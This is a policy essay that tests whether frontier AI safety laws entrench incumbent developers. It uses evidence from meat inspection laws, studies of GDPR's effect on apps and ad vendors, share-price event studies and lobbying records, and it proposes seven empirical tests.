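The Meat Inspection Act of 1906 shows the difference between capture and entrenchment. The packers' testimony about their small competitors satisfies the first half of Newman's test, but the second half is in dispute. Carpenter and Moss's standard requires comparing the Act with a law that would have served the public better, in this case Senator Beveridge's bill. The House changed that bill in ways the packers wanted, making taxpayers pay for inspection and dropping the requirement to date canned meat. There are reasonable arguments for public payment, since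 it also helps small plants, but it is much harder to see what shoppers gained from undated cans. Dropping the date is therefore fairly good evidence of capture, but it is no evidence of entrenchment, because small canners escaped the requirement too.

A law can be partly captured and still worth having. Moss and Carpenter, in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of their book, express this as an inequality. Let B be a regulation's benefits, K its costs and C the amount that capture takes away. The regulation is worth keeping if

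B − K − C > η

where η is the minimum net benefit that justifies having a rule, taken here as zero. Suppose an AI audit law brings benefits of $100 million a year and costs $30 million. If its effect on competition costs customers another $20 million, the public still gains $50 million, and the sensible response is to repair the law. If that effect costs $80 million, the public loses $10 million and would be better off without it.

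Evidence of entrenchment helps to estimate C but not B. For AI, B depends on disasters that may never happen. A law that lowers the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by one in ten thousand is worth $100 million a year, but one that lowers it by one in a million is worth only $1 million. Two people who agree on every fact about startups could therefore still disagree about capture because they estimate B differently. Engstrom (2013) argued more generally that a claim of capture rests on a difficult counterfactual about the public interest.

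### Why support proves so little

Evidence is useful when the competing explanations predict different things. Suppose that a company seeking a barrier against rivals would endorse a certain safety law 90% of the time, and that a company that simply feared the technology would endorse it 80% of the time. An observer who first thought the two motives equally likely should, after an endorsement, raise the probability that the company wants a barrier only from 50% to 53%.

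Suppose the company also backs a clause that hurts it more than its rivals. If a barrier-seeker would do that 10% of the time and a frightened company 50% of the time, the chance that the company is seeking a barrier falls from 53% to about 18%. These percentages are invented to illustrate why a company's position on particular clauses is better evidence than its general statements about wanting regulation.

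Checking who else supported a rule also helps detect entrenchment. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and scholars long treated the decision as a favor to existing stations. A chapter by Moss and Jonathan Decker in Carpenter and Moss's book found no evidence that the stations had exerted improper influence. The stations had little need to, since listeners and radio manufacturers also opposed the expansion, which would have raised costs and lowered the quality of existing broadcasts.

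A company can serve itself at the public's expense by opposing a bill as well as by supporting one. Carpenter and Moss call it "corrosive capture" when firms use their influence to weaken rules, and suspect that this has become much more common than lobbying for barriers to entry. A good test therefore has to be able to detect both.

Where to look for entrenchment also changes over time. In *Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, a review of the book, Lodge (2014) notes that Carpenter uses separate indicators for capture of a statute and capture of an agency. For AI, the evidence so far is mostly in the statutes. New York's and Illinois's laws take effect in 2027, so their regulators have done little that can be judged.

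### The apps that Europe's privacy law removed

Economists have measured how a costly rule, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), affected small firms. The GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. It restricted how companies could use personal data and gave people the right to see, correct and erase it. The maximum fine was 4% of annual revenue or €20 million, whichever was larger, so a developer earning €1 million a year risked a fine of twenty times its revenue. The GDPR protects privacy, not safety, but it applies to firms regardless of revenue, unlike the American state laws on AI, so it is a guide to what can happen when small firms have to comply.

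*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps disappeared each quarter until late 2017, but the number jumped to 600,000 around the time GDPR took effect. Over the surrounding year 1.4 million apps left, about 1.1 million more than usual. The number of new apps fell by 47%, from roughly 200,000 a quarter to 100,000.

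The usual way to isolate a law's effect is to compare firms it covers with similar firms it doesn't. That was impossible here, because the GDPR covers anyone who handles Europeans' data, and even developers with no European users seem to have reacted. In the following year, 42% of apps by EU developers left the store. For developers in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan, the share was between 38% and 50%.

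Janßen and colleagues relied on other clues. Developers deciding whether to build an app look ahead, so new apps should have become scarcer before the deadline. An existing app costs nothing extra until compliance is due, so exits should have come at the deadline. The data showed both patterns. New apps also fell by half in Apple's store, so a change in Google's own policies could not have been the main cause. Because new apps take time to appear in the data, the most recent quarters always seem to have fewer new apps than they really had. The researchers corrected for this by comparing each quarter's new apps at the same age.

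The jump in exits is convincing evidence of the law's effect, because it is hard to think of anything else that would have removed half a million extra apps in that quarter. The fall in entry is weaker evidence, because it began before the law took effect and a maturing market could have slowed new apps in both stores at once. A survey of 650 German developers partly resolves this uncertainty. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed.

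Joel Waldfogel, one of the economists, explained in the Technology Policy Institute's *Joel Waldfogel on Privacy and Innovation* that most of the apps that left had few users, and he was more concerned about apps that never appeared. According to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, the number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%. Nobody can tell in advance which new apps will succeed, so a rule that halves the number of new apps will also remove many successful ones. The researchers estimated that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps. They did not put a value on the extra privacy, so their estimate covers the law's costs but not its benefits.

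### A gain for Google that mostly faded

Under the same law, economists watched a market become more concentrated within days. Websites hire outside companies, or vendors, to place advertisements, count visitors and host videos. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018 and recorded which vendors each site contacted. They used a connection that made them look like a visitor from France.

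In the two days before the deadline, the average site used 14.5 vendors. A week after it, the average was 12.4, a drop of 15%. Sites tended to keep the largest vendors and drop the others, so market concentration rose by 17%, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. By December, both measures had returned to their earlier levels, except in advertising, where sites still used 6% fewer vendors and concentration was still 6% higher.

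Each website chose the suppliers it thought best or least risky, and that produced this result without any clause favoring Google. Something similar could happen under the AI laws if a hospital or bank that has to check a developer's audit summaries decides it is simplest to buy from the best-known developer. A small developer would then lose the sale even if the law exempted it, or perhaps because of the exemption, since it would have no audit to show.

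These researchers had no unregulated group to compare with either, but three-quarters of the drop came within about two days of the deadline, which makes other causes unlikely. Websites had also been adding vendors for years, which probably made the drop look smaller than it was. That growth also makes the December figures hard to interpret. Vendor use may have recovered because the law's effect had worn off, or ordinary growth may have hidden an effect that was still there.

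Weak enforcement could also explain the recovery, because European authorities did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020. A researcher who stopped after a week would have reported a sharp increase in concentration, while one who looked only in December would have found almost none. Entrenchment means a lasting gain, so a study of an AI law would need to follow the market for years and record whether the regulator enforced it.

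Sites with a small share of European visitors also cut more vendors than sites with a large share. The researchers suspect this was because fines depended on a company's worldwide revenue, so a site with few European readers could still face a large fine. The state AI laws cap fines at a flat $1 million or $3 million, which is much less likely to make a large company change its suppliers.

### What investors made of meat laws

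Share prices can reflect an expected gain before any competitor has closed. Economists have used event studies, which measure how share prices respond to news, to examine the 1887 railroad law. In *Stock Price Reaction to Regulation in the Meat Packing Industry*, Johnson, Mittelhammer and Blayney applied the method to 23 companies that slaughtered animals. For 11 federal laws from 1964 to 1987, they measured the companies' returns over three days around each bill's introduction and again around its passage. They usually estimated what the shares would have done anyway from the 60 trading days before each event and the movements of the whole New York Stock Exchange. They also searched the *Wall Street Journal* index for company news that might have moved the shares on the same days.

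| Law | Event | Change in share prices beyond normal |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Packaging and Labeling Act | Passed, 1966 | +3.4% |
| Federal Meat Inspection Act | Introduced, 1967 | −0.8% (not significant) |
| Federal Meat Inspection Act | Passed, 1967 | +1.2% (not significant) |
| Poultry Products Inspection Act | Introduced, 1967 | +4.2% |
| Humane Slaughter Act | Introduced, 1978 | −2.1% |
| Humane Slaughter Act | Passed, 1978 | −2.9% |
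| Poultry Producers Financial Protection Act | Passed, 1987 | −3.8% |

The 1967 Federal Meat Inspection Act is the most relevant case for entrenchment. It required states to run inspection programs that matched federal guidelines, which made it harder for small packers to avoid those rules by selling only within their own state. If investors had expected the act to drive business to the big packers, those companies' shares should have risen, but neither share price movement was large enough to distinguish from ordinary variation.

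The poultry inspection bill shows the limits of the method. Most of the companies in the sample sold beef and pork, and their shares rose when Congress took up stricter rules for chicken. Investors may have expected the bill to raise a competing industry's costs, which would have helped the packers at their rivals' expense. Or they may have expected it to make shoppers trust all meat more, which could have helped everyone. Because the shares would rise in either case, the method can't separate the two explanations.

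With 22 events tested at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone should produce about one significant result. The researchers found five, but at least one of those is shaky. Congress passed the poultry producers' law on 10 November 1987, three weeks after that October's stock market crash. There were too few undisturbed trading days between the bill's introduction on 8 October and its passage, so the researchers' own rules required them to estimate normal variation from before the crash, when prices were much calmer. A 3.8% fall was less unusual in that November than the calculation assumed.

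The sample also had no small plants, because only companies with listed shares have share prices. But it ranged from some of the smallest public companies to some of the largest. A law that entrenches large firms should raise their share prices and lower those of their smaller rivals, so comparing these two groups would have tested entrenchment more directly than averaging them together.

### Seven tests for AI laws

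The following tests apply these methods to frontier AI laws. The third and fourth columns give the results that would support each side.

| Test | Data source | If the law shields incumbents | If it doesn't | Usable now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft clauses against company proposals | Leaked drafts, successive versions of bills, letters to legislators | Companies privately seek duties that reach smaller rivals | Companies privately keep the exemptions they promise in public | Yes |
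| Support for clauses that cost the supporter more than its rivals | Public positions on bills | Rare | Common | Yes |
| Lobbying and political spending against public statements | Lobbying reports, campaign finance filings | Money goes to broader or stricter rules for competitors | Money matches public positions, or goes against all rules | Partly |
| Who writes the tests and pays the evaluators | Statutes, contracts, staff careers | Leading developers do both | Independent experts write the tests, and a common fund pays | Partly |
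| Share prices | Daily prices of large and small AI companies | Large companies rise and small ones fall on surprising news | Both move the same way, or neither moves | Barely |
| Compliance cost by firm size | Surveys of developers, regulators' fee records | Costs are heavy enough to deter firms near the threshold | Costs are too small to change anyone's plans | No |
| Covered developers and new entrants | Illinois's public list, model releases, investment in new labs | Entry falls after the laws take effect | Entry follows its earlier trend | Only a starting point |

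### Drafts, money and the clauses companies support

The first test can be applied to Anthropic's leaked bill because it was a private text on a subject the company had already discussed in public. The private version kept the exemption for startups but was easier on the companies it covered. OpenAI also sought lighter duties for itself when it lobbied in Brussels in 2022. Both cases fit corrosive capture better than a plan to keep out newcomers.

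Legislators' changes to their bills are another source of evidence. When California and New York dropped outside audits from their bills, the laws moved toward what a developer would probably prefer, which could satisfy Carpenter and Moss's second requirement. The third is harder to meet, because it requires showing that the companies asked for the change and that legislators made it because they asked.

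Whether companies support clauses that cost them more than their rivals depends on which rivals are compared. OpenAI and Anthropic supported an Illinois law that exempts startups. But if compliance costs $10 million a year, that is about 0.02% of revenue for a company as large as Anthropic and 2% for one that has just passed $500 million in annual revenue and is trying to catch up. If the state laws entrench anyone, the effect should appear first among these middle-sized developers.

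Two clauses in Anthropic's proposals, the June framework's channel for reporting distillation and the leaked bill's 45-day suspension, fail this test because they would favor the largest developers. Neither is central to its proposal, but both are worth checking for in any bill Congress takes up.

Spending records are harder to interpret. Federal lobbyists report every quarter which bills they worked on and roughly how much their clients spent, but they don't have to say which side they took. A report that lists the FRONTIER Act would not show whether the client wanted a lower threshold or weaker audits. Campaign filings are clearer, because political groups usually have a known position. Anthropic's $20 million went to a group supporting candidates who favor AI safety rules, which matches the company's public position. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund Leading the Future, which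 opposed New York's RAISE Act, though OpenAI welcomed that law when the governor signed it. The money is Brockman's, not the company's, so it does not prove that OpenAI's endorsement was insincere. It also supported having fewer state rules, whereas a company trying to burden its rivals with regulation would want more.

Much of the influence that worries people never appears in such filings. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for their 2024 paper *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. The experts mainly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that overemphasized some goals at the expense of others. They most often described companies exerting influence through agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers consider important. This came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence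 over academic research in 10, and control of information in nine.

These are the informed opinions of 17 people, who can't represent a whole field. The opinions also don't measure what happened to any law. But the experts' main fear was what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, and most of the channels the experts named leave no record in a lobbying report. To trace those channels, a researcher would need to know which companies fund academic work on AI policy and where government advisers used to work.

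The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, argues that AI safety advocates can shape how lawmakers see the issue, which gives companies cover to seek rules that burden smaller competitors. It admits that many advocates are sincere and argues mainly from motive, saying the AI market is so competitive that established companies have good reason to want protection. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, a motive is grounds for suspicion but not proof. The institute also expects companies to get legal categories drawn so that costs fall on other firms, but so far the state laws have put almost all their duties on the largest developers.

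### Test writers, evaluators and share prices

The 2026 proposals and laws are mixed on who controls the tests. OpenAI wanted the leading developers to help design some of the government's measurements. Illinois restricts conflicts of interest but lets developers pay their own auditors. Anthropic's October draft dropped the common fund that its June framework had suggested.

Industry involvement is not enough to prove capture here either. Moss and Carpenter discuss a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, in which a regulator of a complex industry has to get its information from the companies. The regulator's decisions may then favor the companies even if it is trying to serve the public, and the result can still be better than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated. Few people outside the leading AI companies know how to test a frontier model, so the government would need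 the companies' help under any system.

A better test would compare new standards with what the leading companies were already doing. California and New York require developers to publish descriptions of their models' safety evaluations. When a government issues official tests, a researcher could check these documents to see which companies had already run them. If the standard matched one company's existing practice and forced everyone else to change, it would resemble the medieval rule that made all English cloth match London's. If every developer had to add tests, entrenchment would be a less plausible explanation.

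Share prices can't yet provide much evidence. The meat study normally needed 60 days of trading to estimate how a share moved in ordinary times, and Anthropic had been listed for fewer than 60 trading days when its shares jumped on 30 November. The larger listed developers have long trading histories but also have many other businesses. If AI models account for a tenth of a company's value, a law that made that business 10% more valuable would raise the share price by only 1%, which is a normal day's movement.

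The event also has to surprise investors. The Illinois House passed SB 315 by 110 to 0, which probably gave them little new information. Governor Newsom's veto of SB 1047 in 2024 would have been a better test because its outcome was uncertain, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares then. A close vote in Congress would be more useful, especially if investors could also trade the shares of smaller AI companies. As with the poultry bill, researchers would have to see the large companies' shares rise and the small companies' shares fall before concluding that investors expected a barrier.

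### Costs and newcomers after 2027

Developers have yet to incur most of the state laws' costs. The German survey of app developers is a good model for measuring them. A researcher could ask developers on both sides of the revenue threshold what they spent and whether they delayed or dropped a model. The survey should also try to reach companies that closed or gave up on building frontier models, because the German survey could reach only developers still in business.

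Counting newcomers is the most direct test of entrenchment, but with so few companies it will be slow. Suppose one new developer a year would normally reach the frontier, and a law cuts this to one every two years. After ten years, there would be about five newcomers instead of ten. But even if the law had no effect, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing five or fewer, so a law that halved entry could go undetected by the usual 5% standard. Janßen and colleagues could detect the effect they studied within months because they tracked millions of apps.

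Researchers will therefore need to study larger groups of companies. One is developers just below a threshold. If a surprising number of them stay at $450 million in revenue, or train models slightly below the compute threshold, they are probably avoiding the law. Another is new labs that would have to comply, whose investment can be compared with that of AI companies that build on existing models and are exempt. If investment in both fell in 2027, the cause would more likely be a weaker market or higher interest rates, but if only the labs lost funding, the laws would be a plausible cause. Comparing states would not work as well, because a developer in Texas that sells its models in California has to follow California's rules, just as Indian app developers had to follow Europe's.

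Any such study also needs a record of the market before the laws took hold. The R Street Institute reports that five or six companies have taken turns leading the field, with about ten more close behind, and that the price of AI models, adjusted for quality, has fallen by about 80% since 2023. If the group behind the leaders shrinks after 2027, the reason could be rising training costs, which were already making it harder to compete. The laws would be a more likely cause if companies that could still afford to train frontier models began staying just below the thresholds.
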